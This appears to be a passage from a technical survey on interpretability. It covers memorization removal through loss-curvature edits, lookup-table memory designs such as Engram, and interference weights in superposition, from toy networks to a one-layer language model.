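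Earlier research found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved. A small change to the relevant weights makes the model lose the exact wording, and the loss on that example rises steeply. Merullo and colleagues instead average the curvature over many texts. Suppose one direction in weight space matters only for a single memorized passage among 10,000 texts, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the others. Its average curvature is 0.01. A direction involved in a grammar rule might have a curvature of only 1 on any text, but if every text uses the rule, the average is also 1. Ranking directions by average curvature therefore puts widely used ones at the top and those used by single examples at the bottom, without requiring anyone to identify which texts the model memorized.

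Computing every curvature exactly is infeasible. A matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, and a full account of how each pair of weights affects the loss has about 2 quadrillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces it with two tables that have 137 million entries between them. The procedure for one weight matrix *W* is:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text. At each token, record the vector *a* that enters the matrix and the gradient *g*, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the matrix's output.
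2. Average the products a aᵀ over all tokens to get a matrix *A*, and average g gᵀ to get *G*.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. Those of *A* are input directions v₁, v₂, …, each with a number μ that measures how strongly inputs vary along it. Those of *G* are output directions u₁, u₂, …, each with a number λ that measures how strongly the loss responds to it.
4. Estimate the curvature for each pair of directions as λᵢμⱼ.

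Each pair corresponds to one component of *W*, which reads the input along vⱼ and writes to the output along uᵢ with strength uᵢᵀW vⱼ. The components add up to *W*. The estimate is rough because multiplying λ by μ treats inputs and gradients as independent.

The edit keeps the highest-curvature components that together account for 60% of the total estimated curvature, and sets the rest to zero. Merullo and colleagues applied it to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model. The curvature estimates needed no labels, but they used known memorized passages to choose the layers and the threshold.

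### What the model could no longer recite

To test recitation, Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 passages from the training data for which the model, given 64 tokens, could supply the next 48. They used half to choose the settings and half for testing. They also tested whether the model could supply the last eight tokens of 512 historical quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. It equals 2 raised to the average number of bits needed per token, so lower is better.

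| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

BalancedSubnet, an existing method, learns which parameters to remove by training on examples of the text it should suppress. It worked well on the kind of passages it had trained on but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit suppressed both, which suggests that the network stores memorized texts in partly similar ways.

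Curvature may not best describe what they have in common, though. The singular-value edit did just as well on this model, and it uses no data about the loss, only how strongly the matrix amplifies its input along each component. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the smaller 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which could still recite 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the singular-value edit.

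Recitation is also easy to break. A model that predicts each token correctly 93% of the time, with independent errors, gets 48 in a row right only 3% of the time. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found that recitation also depends on attention heads. Removing redundant heads from GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models made them recite less but largely preserved their language modelling. So the weights deleted from OLMo-2 may be necessary for recitation without containing the text. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased any memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

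Recited text isn't necessarily arbitrary either. One passage that OLMo-2 had memorized is a list of numbers that mostly go up by ten. A short rule describes much of that list, even if the model stored it word for word. Other memorized passages are lists of HTML tags and website boilerplate.

The rise in perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84 means that the edited model's loss on ordinary text is about a quarter of a bit per token higher. An explanation that reproduced the edited model perfectly would therefore predict that text worse than the original model by the same amount. Some of the deleted weights evidently help predict text that the model hasn't memorized.

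### Random labels in a vision model

We can more easily tell what an edit removed when we know which data are arbitrary. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with 86 million parameters and gave 10% of its training images random labels, which the classifier could learn only by memorization. They then applied the curvature edit to the classifier's first and last MLP layers.

Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorized label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the memorized label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier had learned enough to recognize most of the mislabelled images, but the memorized labels had overridden the true ones.

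This is the best evidence that arbitrary content can be separated. The separation is incomplete, because the edit recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the random labels. A classifier trained without random labels reached 77.2% on new images.

### A gradient from recitation to reasoning

Merullo and colleagues also gave the edited OLMo-2 7B a range of standard tests and compared its scores with those of the original model.

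| Kind of task | Share of the original score retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the edited model kept 83% of its score when it had to answer from memory and 95% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page, so the edit damaged recall more than reading. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes a similar ordering, in which memorization has the strongest effect on factual questions and a weaker effect on reasoning and translation.

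The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. The researchers tested 26 kinds of factual relation and sorted them by a rough proxy for how common they are in training data. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few percentage points. On the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, it fell by 78% relative to the original. But both kinds of fact are arbitrary entries in a table that can't be derived from a rule. The edit affected them differently because one kind comes up more often.

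Part of the gradient may come from the form of the tests. The recitation test requires 48 correct tokens, while many factual questions need only a few. Mathematical word problems take several calculations, and a single error spoils the answer. If a problem takes four calculations and the edited model gets each one right 90% as often as before, it retains 66% of its score, the same share it retained on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Accumulated errors can't explain the whole loss, because the model also got much worse at single sums with two-digit numbers.

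After the edit, the model kept about three-quarters or more of its score on questions answered from memory, so anyone trying to explain the remaining weights would still have to account for most of the table of facts. Deleting more components or editing more layers might remove more facts, but would presumably also damage other abilities.

### Is arithmetic memorized?

In one word problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. Its reasoning matched the original model's word for word until the last step, where it added the numbers and got 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on a test of multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, a loss well above the range in the table. Yet its accuracy at evaluating expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

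Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorized the answers to individual sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Average curvature can't distinguish between them, because if few of the sampled texts contain arithmetic, the weights that do it will look flat either way. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a shorter account by the same researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, leans towards the first explanation, comparing the model's arithmetic to the multiplication tables that people learn by heart.

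Research on other models gives more support to the second. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (May 2026) describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers as positions on circles. On a circle for the last digit, 7 and 47 are at the same point, and adding 5 moves both to the position for 2. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews earlier findings that language models represent numbers with periodic functions and use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds.

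There is also direct evidence that arithmetic relies on specialized parts of the network. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites experiments in which disabling a set of arithmetic neurons ruined arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively unaffected. Some of these neurons respond when a number falls in a certain range, others when it has a certain remainder or digit pattern. The network combines many such rules of thumb to produce an answer, which is messier than the method taught at school but still very different from storing a list of sums.

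Comparing common sums with rare ones could test whether OLMo-2 memorized each sum separately. If so, the edit should damage rare sums more, as it did with rare facts. Damage to a shared mechanism should affect both about equally.

Whichever explanation is right, arithmetic has a short description. Listing all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 takes at most about 76,000 bits, but one line of code produces the whole list. So the edit sorts weights by how widely the model uses them, not by whether the computation they perform is compressible. It can delete a rarely used rule and keep an arbitrary but common fact.

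### An independent test with exact curvature

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea on much smaller networks, where they could calculate each layer's curvature without the K-FAC approximation. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and added 500 images of random noise with random labels. Keeping only the 45 or so most curved directions in the first layer gave nearly the best possible accuracy on real photographs but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as the researchers kept more directions, so no cut-off could separate the two kinds of image.

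The result also depended on the data used to measure curvature. In a second experiment, the researchers gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they measured curvature only on correctly labelled photographs, the most curved directions across the whole network mainly supported the true classification. When they included the mislabelled ones, they found this separation only in some individual layers. The clearest separation therefore required knowing which examples were arbitrary, and nobody knows this for a language model's training data.

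A simple linear model shows why a clean cut can be impossible. Bernstein and colleagues gave it *r* informative features and *d* useless ones, which are random numbers with a variance of 1. With *n* training examples, some of them mislabelled, the model uses the useless features to memorize the errors. An informative feature stands out from the useless ones only if its variance is above

1 + √(d / (n − r)).

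With 2,500 useless features and n − r = 10,000, the threshold is 1.5. An informative feature with a variance of 1.2 is below it and gets mixed up with the useless ones, so deleting low-variance directions removes real knowledge along with memorized errors. More training examples lower the threshold, but never below 1. The loss of arithmetic in OLMo-2 could have a similar cause, if arithmetic is useful but too rare to stand out.

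Individual entries were not always separable from each other, either. Bernstein and colleagues took one noise image at a time and deleted the nine directions that mattered most for it. Accuracy across all the noise images dropped from 100% to 75.6%, while deleting the directions for one photograph hardly affected accuracy on other photographs. The network had apparently stored the noise images in overlapping directions.

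The follow-up confirms that removing memorized content can reveal a more general ability. Small transformers trained on a limited set of regression problems first learned to solve new problems, then got worse at them as they memorized the training set. Deleting low-curvature components from an MLP layer recovered about half of the lost performance. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern may be quite different in larger models.

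### Building the lookup table separately

Instead of separating memorized content after training, developers can give a model a separate place to store it. Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University, adds a large lookup table to a transformer. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it works:

1. At each position in the text, a fixed hash function turns the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers. The model uses eight different hash functions for each length, so two phrases that share one row rarely share all of them.
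2. The model fetches the vectors stored in those rows and joins them together.
3. A gate compares the result with the model's current vector for that position, which reflects the earlier text. It produces a number between 0 and 1, close to 0 if the two don't fit.
4. The model multiplies the fetched information by this number and, after a small smoothing step, adds it to the current vector.

The main experiment compared two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion parameters each. In one, a table with 5.7 billion parameters replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer. The model with the table did better on most tests. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later model, also has Engram layers.

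Cheng and colleagues then switched the table off in the trained model. The model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual questions but 81–93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. That may be too strong, because the model had always trained with the table, so switching it off also removed input that later layers relied on. Adding the table had raised the TriviaQA score only from 48.8% to 50.7%, while the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 50.9% to 55.9%.

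Another possibility is that the table mostly helps the model recognize names and phrases. An ordinary transformer can take about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person and not a country. If the table does this, switching it off would prevent later layers from finding facts they store. This would fit the Google DeepMind team's best guess about Pythia, that its early MLPs combine the parts of a name into a vector from which later layers read many attributes.

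Engram's lookup mechanism is easy to explain because its designers wrote the hash function, so anyone can calculate which rows a phrase uses. The contents of the rows are no shorter than before and still hard to interpret. Each row holds numbers learned in training, and many phrases share it because there are nearly a quadrillion possible three-token phrases.

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a way to store facts in readable form in an external database. Before training, a small annotator model finds facts about people, places and other entities in the text and copies them into the database. The language model learns to look them up there instead of storing them in its weights. An auditor could search the database directly, but any arbitrary fact the annotator missed could still end up in the weights.

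## Interference in toy networks: weights the model would be better off without

Interference is the other main candidate for computation with no short description. It is hard to identify in a language model because nobody has a list of the model's true features. Researchers therefore first studied it in toy networks, where they could choose the features.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced the standard toy network. Its input *x* lists the strengths of *n* features. Each strength is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into *m* dimensions and tries to recover it:

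h = W x, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column *i* of *W* is the direction of feature *i*, and multiplying by Wᵀ projects *h* onto every direction in turn. The network then adds a constant *b* (the bias), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

x′ = ReLU(WᵀW x + b).

Each entry of the *n*-by-*n* table WᵀW is a virtual weight, the direct effect of one feature on another, which we find by multiplying the matrices between them. A perfect copying network would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, but this is impossible when *n* is larger than *m*.

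Elhage and colleagues found that when a network represents five equally important features in two dimensions, and each feature is active 5% of the time, the feature directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. If the directions have length 1, the table contains five ones, ten entries of 0.309 and ten of −0.809.

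A bias of −0.309 exactly cancels the positive overlaps. If we number the features in order around the pentagon, the network gives these outputs:

| Features present at strength 1 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network identifies a single feature correctly but understates its strength. Trained networks correct this by making the directions slightly longer. The network also handles neighbours correctly. But when features 1 and 3 are present, they suppress each other and both add to the reading of feature 2, so the network reports only feature 2, which is absent.

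At 5% activity, only about 1% of inputs consist of two features that aren't neighbours. But most inputs contain no features, so the network fails this way on about one in twenty of the inputs that contain any.

### Two definitions

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note that they describe as very preliminary, treat the toy network as a compressed version of a simple circuit that copies each feature. They call the virtual weights that implement the circuit real weights, and those that come from squeezing it through too few dimensions interference weights. They define the second kind in two ways:

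1. Interference is the difference between the observed virtual weight and the ideal one, which the network would have without the compression.
2. An interference weight is one that doesn't help performance. To test a weight, we set that one entry of the table to zero, leave everything else alone, and see whether the loss rises.

The pentagon shows how these can differ. On the first definition, the weight of −0.809 from feature 1 to feature 3 is all interference, because the ideal weight is zero. The second definition depends on the weight's effects. Removing it changes nothing when only one feature is present. When features 1 and 3 are both present, removing it raises the output for feature 3 from 0 to 0.69, which is much closer to the truth. The weight helps when features 1, 2 and 4 are present, because it cancels cross-talk that would otherwise produce a false output for feature 3. But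 that combination is much rarer, so the weight is harmful on average.

It is less clear whether the network would be better off without the weight of 0.309 from feature 1 to feature 2. The weight contributes to the false positive for feature 2 when features 1 and 3 are present. But when features 1 and 2 are present, it offsets the bias, and without it the output for feature 2 would drop from 1 to 0.69. When the features are at full strength, these two effects on the squared error cancel exactly. The weight therefore counts as 0.309 of interference under the first definition, but under the second it makes no net difference to pairs.

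The first definition can also split a single weight into a real part and an interference part, while the second classifies whole weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applies the second definition to a trained transformer and counts both irrelevant and harmful weights as interference.

### Telling the two kinds of weight apart

Olah and colleagues trained a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active 2% of the time. Its table has 10,000 virtual weights, and only the 100 on the diagonal belong to the copying circuit. No arrangement of the directions can make all the others small. If every direction has length 1, the table has at most 20 nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to 100, so their squares add up to at least 20 × 5² = 500. The squared weights have the same sum. The diagonal contributes 100, which leaves at least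 400 for the other 9,900 weights, so their root-mean-square size is at least 0.2.

To see which weights the task requires, the researchers trained a second network from a different random seed and compared the two tables entry by entry. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The researchers had stopped training both networks early because this gave patterns more like those in real models. With more training, the interference weights became more regular but still differed between the networks, while the real weights matched perfectly.

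In this network, real weights are mostly larger than interference weights, so a size cut-off works well. Olah and colleagues had seen a harder case in a language model, where the two overlapped in size. To reproduce it, they replaced copying with a more complicated circuit, y = ReLU(A x + v), and trained a network to approximate it with separate matrices for compressing and expanding:

y′ = ReLU(W_up W_down x + b).

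This network has 128 features in 16 dimensions. The features fall into eight blocks of 16, and the circuit connects features only within a block. A tenth of the possible connections within each block exist, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. That makes about 205 real connections among 16,384 virtual weights. Many of them are weak, and the virtual weights that implement them overlap in size with the interference weights. The researchers found it tricky to get this overlap while keeping the comparison between seeds informative, and they couldn't keep it when they trained the networks to convergence.

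Removing the weights one at a time would still identify the harmful ones, but the compute required grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features have 100 trillion virtual weights between them. Olah and colleagues therefore tried four scores that need less compute. In the table, U is the virtual weight from input feature *j* to output *i*.

| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
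| Size | U |
| Expected attribution | U × the average strength of *j*, counted as zero whenever output *i* is zero |
| Target-weighted attribution | U × the average strength of *j*, with each input weighted by the size of output *i* |
| Frequency | The share of inputs on which *j* and output *i* are both active |

They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, and checked how well each score identified the real weights. Because missing an unimportant real weight does little damage, they also measured the selected weights' share of the total benefit. They considered the results on this measure much more promising.

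Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, rebuilt the harder network, changing only that the compressing matrix stayed fixed during training. They then used gradient descent to learn a ranking of the virtual weights that keeps the loss as low as possible as the lower-ranked ones are removed. This ranking was much better than the four scores that take little compute. Removing enough of the lowest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping the complete table, so the network would be better off without some of its weights, even when many are removed at once. But the method learns a separate score for every virtual weight, so the problem of scale remains.

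The compressed network can't benefit from this cleaning, although someone explaining the network can write down the cleaner table. In the copying circuit, for example, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere needs as many dimensions as it has features, and the compressed network has fewer.

### One weight can serve two circuits

Olah and colleagues now doubt that a compressed network's weights are generally the sum of the weights of all the small circuits in it. If they were, we could look for the separate terms of the sum.

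One example has two features that must each be multiplied by 2, and only one dimension to hold them. The network stores the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so a single weight of 2 doubles both. Adding the weights of two separate doubling circuits would wrongly give 4. In this case the shared weight behaves more like the larger of the two weights than like their sum.

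One could call this weight a single component that doubles whatever is in the dimension. That description is harder to apply when circuits only partly share a weight and would each need a different value for it, as in the network with 128 features. Methods that split a network's weights into a sum of parts may then have no correct split to find. Compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a short list of sums, would have the same problem because it also assumes that the whole is a sum of parts.

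### Does interference have a short description?

The feature directions determine the table of virtual weights. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, these directions are the 2,000 numbers in *W*. Even *W* contains more than we need, because rotating all the directions together leaves the table unchanged. Accounting for these rotations removes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 numbers and leaves 1,810. Any further reduction has to come from regularity in how the directions are arranged.

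A pentagon can be described in one sentence, and Elhage and colleagues found similar regularity in a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Its features formed small groups with simple shapes, such as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The groups were at right angles to each other, so features in different groups didn't interfere. Over a wide range of activity levels, the network represented about 60 of the features in 30 pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

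Even such a regular arrangement has an arbitrary part. All 400 features are statistically identical, so the network's choice of which ones to represent and how to pair them depends only on chance. Specifying the 60 it represents takes about 240 bits, and specifying the pairs takes another 134. The total of 374 bits is about 500 times shorter than the 12,000 entries of *W* at 16 bits each. The list of pairs is like the contents of a lookup table, whose mechanism corresponds to the regular shape.

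Irregular arrangements are harder to describe. When Olah and colleagues made each feature active only 0.1% of the time, they found no clean geometry, though the interference weights stayed below a fairly sharp upper limit. We can state this limit briefly, but not the individual weights beneath it. If two unrelated features happen to overlap by 0.13, their meanings don't explain that number. Unless we retrain the network, we have to either list the feature directions or leave out the exact values.

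Real features are correlated, which makes some interference more predictable. Olah and colleagues trained a network on two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets never occurred together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very negative. Knowing whether two features occur together therefore tells us something about the likely size of the interference between them, but not its exact value.

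Overlap can be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes networks in which "December" helps to reconstruct the related word "Christmas", and the months of the year form a circle. Removing a helpful overlap would raise the loss, so it isn't interference under the second definition. The apparent noise in these cases partly reflects regularities in the data, which may have a short description.

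The average level of interference also depends on how the features are used. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that overlap alone is an incomplete measure. Two features that never occur together could overlap strongly without disturbing each other.

### Can an explanation leave interference out?

Olah and colleagues suggest that whether a network's circuits can be explained globally may depend mainly on whether interference can be ignored. They think it quite likely that it can be when the aim is alignment, meaning that a model pursues the goals its developers intended, but they aren't fully convinced. They also consider a weaker claim, that interference matters much less than the real weights. One argument for ignoring interference is that training strengthens weights that lower the loss, so a goal or skill that training produced should mostly appear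 in the real weights.

But interference is still part of what the network computes. In the pentagon, the explanation "the network copies its input" describes the intended circuit perfectly. When features 1 and 3 are active, it predicts that the network will output features 1 and 3, but the network outputs feature 2. The prediction is a better answer to the task than the network's output, but it is wrong about what the network does. In general, removing harmful weights can lower both the loss and the fidelity, if we measure fidelity by agreement with the network's outputs. So showing that an explanation performs the task as well as the network does isn't enough to show that it is faithful.

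An attacker can also search for the inputs on which interference matters most. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a network to make a mistake. Elhage and colleagues observed that the most efficient way to change one feature's reading is to nudge every feature in proportion to its overlap with that one. For 100 features of length 1, spread as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, this moves the reading √5, or about 2.2, times as far as the best nudge of the same size in a network without superposition. In their experiments, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed.

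Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested how predictable these attacks are. They trained small networks to identify the class with the most evidence in the input, after compressing that evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes. They calculated the best attack from the feature directions and compared it with attacks that a standard algorithm found without using that calculation. The two agreed closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the networks had a dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

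The same attack had a 98% success rate on networks trained from different seeds when there were strong correlations throughout the data, and a 5% success rate when the features were uncorrelated. Correlated data can give two networks nearly the same interference, so agreement between them doesn't prove that a weight is real.

Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between class directions in image classifiers to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when they squeezed the classes into two dimensions and 0.16 when they used ten dimensions. Interference is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples, but it may not cause all of them.

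Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions on a mixture of ordinary inputs and inputs altered to fool them. This made the networks more robust and reduced superposition. In the one pair they compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference as the robust one. They also found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust versions of the image classifier ResNet18 more accurately. This suggests less superposition, but only indirectly, because nobody can measure superposition in a real network. Nor can anyone adjust it to see whether robustness changes.

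If Gorton and Lewis are right, a network can become both more robust and easier to explain, but only by representing fewer features. Elhage and colleagues found that completely removing superposition from their toy networks required training against attacks 80% as large as the inputs.

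## Interference in a one-layer language model, measured weight by weight

In the toy networks, researchers knew which virtual weights the task required because they had designed the task. Nobody knows this for a language model. Anthropic had noticed that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the features they connect never occurred together, but it had no further evidence that these weights were interference. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson therefore trained a model small enough that they could measure what individual virtual weights do. They found clear cases of interference and could delete most of the virtual weights without making the model much worse, but the remaining weights still greatly outnumbered the original network's parameters.

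### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million virtual weights

The model is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads followed by an MLP with 1,024 neurons. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time, and keeps a 256-dimensional vector for each token it reads. Of its 2.9 million parameters, about 2.1 million are in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores for the next token. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens of English and code. Its loss on new text is 3.38 nats per token, which is 4.94 nats lower than the 8.32 it would get by guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens.

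A basis is the set of units in which we describe a model. Tokens and positions make good units because their meaning is clear, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network that reads the MLP layer's input and predicts its output. It has 4,096 features and is trained to use only a few at a time. Its predictions are imperfect, so at each token the researchers add the difference between the MLP layer's actual output and the prediction.

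The basis then consists of 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, 4,096 features and 4,096 possible outputs. Multiplying the matrices between these units gives six families of virtual weights:

| From | To | Route | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token or position | Output | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Token or position | Feature | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Feature | Output | Direct | 16.8 million |
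| Token or position | Output | Through each attention head | 83.9 million |
| Token or position | Feature | Through each attention head | 83.9 million |
| Token or position | Token or position | Sets how much each head attends from one to the other | 104.9 million |

With the correction included, these 331 million virtual weights reproduce the transformer's output exactly. This works because the model has no normalization, a step in most transformers that rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the input. Without it, every route is a fixed product of matrices.

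The table of virtual weights is highly redundant, since all 331 million are computed from about 4.5 million numbers in the matrices of the transformer and transcoder. But each of those numbers affects thousands of virtual weights, so we can't interpret it on its own. A virtual weight does have a simple literal meaning, such as "the token IN raises the score of E by this much".

### How the model completes ACETYLCHOLINE

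The training text includes academic titles in capitals, and the model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter. After the token "IN", it has to predict "E". Each possible next token gets a score with three parts: one directly from the current token and its position, one through attention, and one through the MLP layer. The direct part is highest for "Mrs", the attention part for "ely", and the MLP part for "ATION", which would make the non-existent word ACETYLCHOLINATION. But "E" scores fairly high in all three.

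The direct weights from the token "IN" alone also look strange. The largest one raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. If training had adjusted a separate number for each pair of tokens, nothing in the data would have made this one large. The likely cause is superposition, because thousands of tokens share 256 dimensions.

The strange result in this example can't be due to badly chosen transcoder features, because the weight connects a token directly to an output.

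### Effectiveness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. The first score, effectiveness, estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. It approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in nats:

effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)].

Here *a* lists how much the weight adds to each possible next token's score, and *p* lists the probabilities the model gives those tokens. Var_p(a) is the variance of *a*, with each token counted in proportion to its probability, and E is the average over the text. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

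If the weight affects the score of only one token *j*, the formula becomes

effectiveness(w) = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)],

where *s* is the strength of the source (for a token, 1 when it is the current token and 0 otherwise). Suppose a weight of 3 points to a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Whenever the source is present, the expression inside the average, with the factors in front, comes to 0.000045. For a weight of 1 that points to a token with a probability of 30%, it comes to 0.105, over 2,000 times as much. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it points to a token that the rest of the model makes very improbable.

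The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". "T" ranks first by effectiveness and "E" second, and the other tokens near the top are also plausible continuations in capitals.

The researchers calculated effectiveness for all 331 million virtual weights over about 537 million tokens. For weights into a feature, they recalculated the feature's activation without each weight, so the score also covers weights that keep a feature switched off. For the weights that control attention, they used a calculation that is only approximate when a token occurs more than once in the text.

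### Helpfulness

Effectiveness measures the size of a weight's influence but doesn't show whether the influence improves the predictions. Helpfulness is the average change in loss when we remove the weight. It is positive if the loss rises, and negative if the model does better without the weight. For a weight that affects only one output token *j*, it equals

E[ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + (s w if *j* is the correct token, otherwise 0)].

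Suppose a weight of 1 from "IN" to "E" is active and the model gives "E" a probability of 30%. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 nats if "E" is correct and lowers it by 0.21 nats if another token is correct. The weight therefore helps on average if "E" is correct in more than 21% of these cases. Because "utions" is never correct after "IN", the weight from "IN" to "utions" raises the loss slightly every time "IN" appears.

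Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of data to tell whether a weight helps or hurts on average. Calculating helpfulness takes little compute for the three families that lead to an output, but too much to cover every weight in the other three. Turner and colleagues therefore measured one random sample of 7,765 weights and another of 1,111, chosen to include more of the extreme values of effectiveness. They used a billion tokens for each estimate.

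An explanation can omit ineffective weights and stay faithful to the model, because removing them barely changes the output. Omitting harmful but effective weights lowers the loss but also makes the explanation less faithful, as in the toy networks.

### When the largest weights are misleading

The largest virtual weights are useful for some features and interference for others. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights connect it to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights connect it to tokens in Arabic script, and they are harmful or have little effect. Ranking this feature's weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but other harmful weights are still mixed in with the helpful ones.

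In a third case, the scores helped the researchers work out a mechanism. One feature responds strongly to line breaks in blocks of code that declare a series of variables or functions. Position in the text affects this feature both directly and through attention, but the two effects almost exactly cancel, adding up to a roughly constant amount. The feature's largest direct positive weights come from positions, so the direct weights alone suggest that it depends on position.

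The direct weights that most affect this feature come from the line break and other whitespace tokens, and the weights from the other whitespace tokens are strongly negative. Attention brings in evidence from tokens such as "public" that the text is code, and the negative weights greatly increase the evidence needed to activate the feature at spaces and tabs. So the feature activates at a line break when the earlier text looks like a list of declarations. This account predicts roughly when the feature activates, but not exactly how strongly.

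For this feature, a single constant can roughly replace 5,120 weights from positions: 1,024 direct ones and 1,024 through each of four heads. The researchers show the cancellation for only one feature. If it held for all 4,096 features, about 21 million virtual weights would reduce to 4,096 constants.

### How many weights can be removed

A typical weight from "IN" to an output is about a third as large as the largest, but the typical effectiveness is only a ten-thousandth of the highest. Nearly all the influence therefore comes from a small share of these weights. But Turner and colleagues found no clear gap between effective and ineffective weights, so any cut-off is a matter of choice.

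They removed virtual weights from all six families, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The last column of the table shows the added loss divided by 4.94 nats, the model's improvement over uniform guessing.

| Weights kept | Number kept | Multiple of the transformer's parameters | Added loss (nats per token) | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 63 | 0.0001 | 0.003% |
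| 30% | 99 million | 34 | 0.011 | 0.2% |
| 15% | 50 million | 17 | 0.070 | 1.4% |

Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones did much more damage. With only 1% of the weights left, about as many as the transformer has parameters, the model predicted much worse.

The added loss may understate how much the outputs changed, because removing a harmful weight lowers the loss, which can offset the increase from removing a helpful one. Almost all of the most effective weights are helpful, though. In each family, the most effective helpful weight in the sample was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, some were helpful and others harmful.

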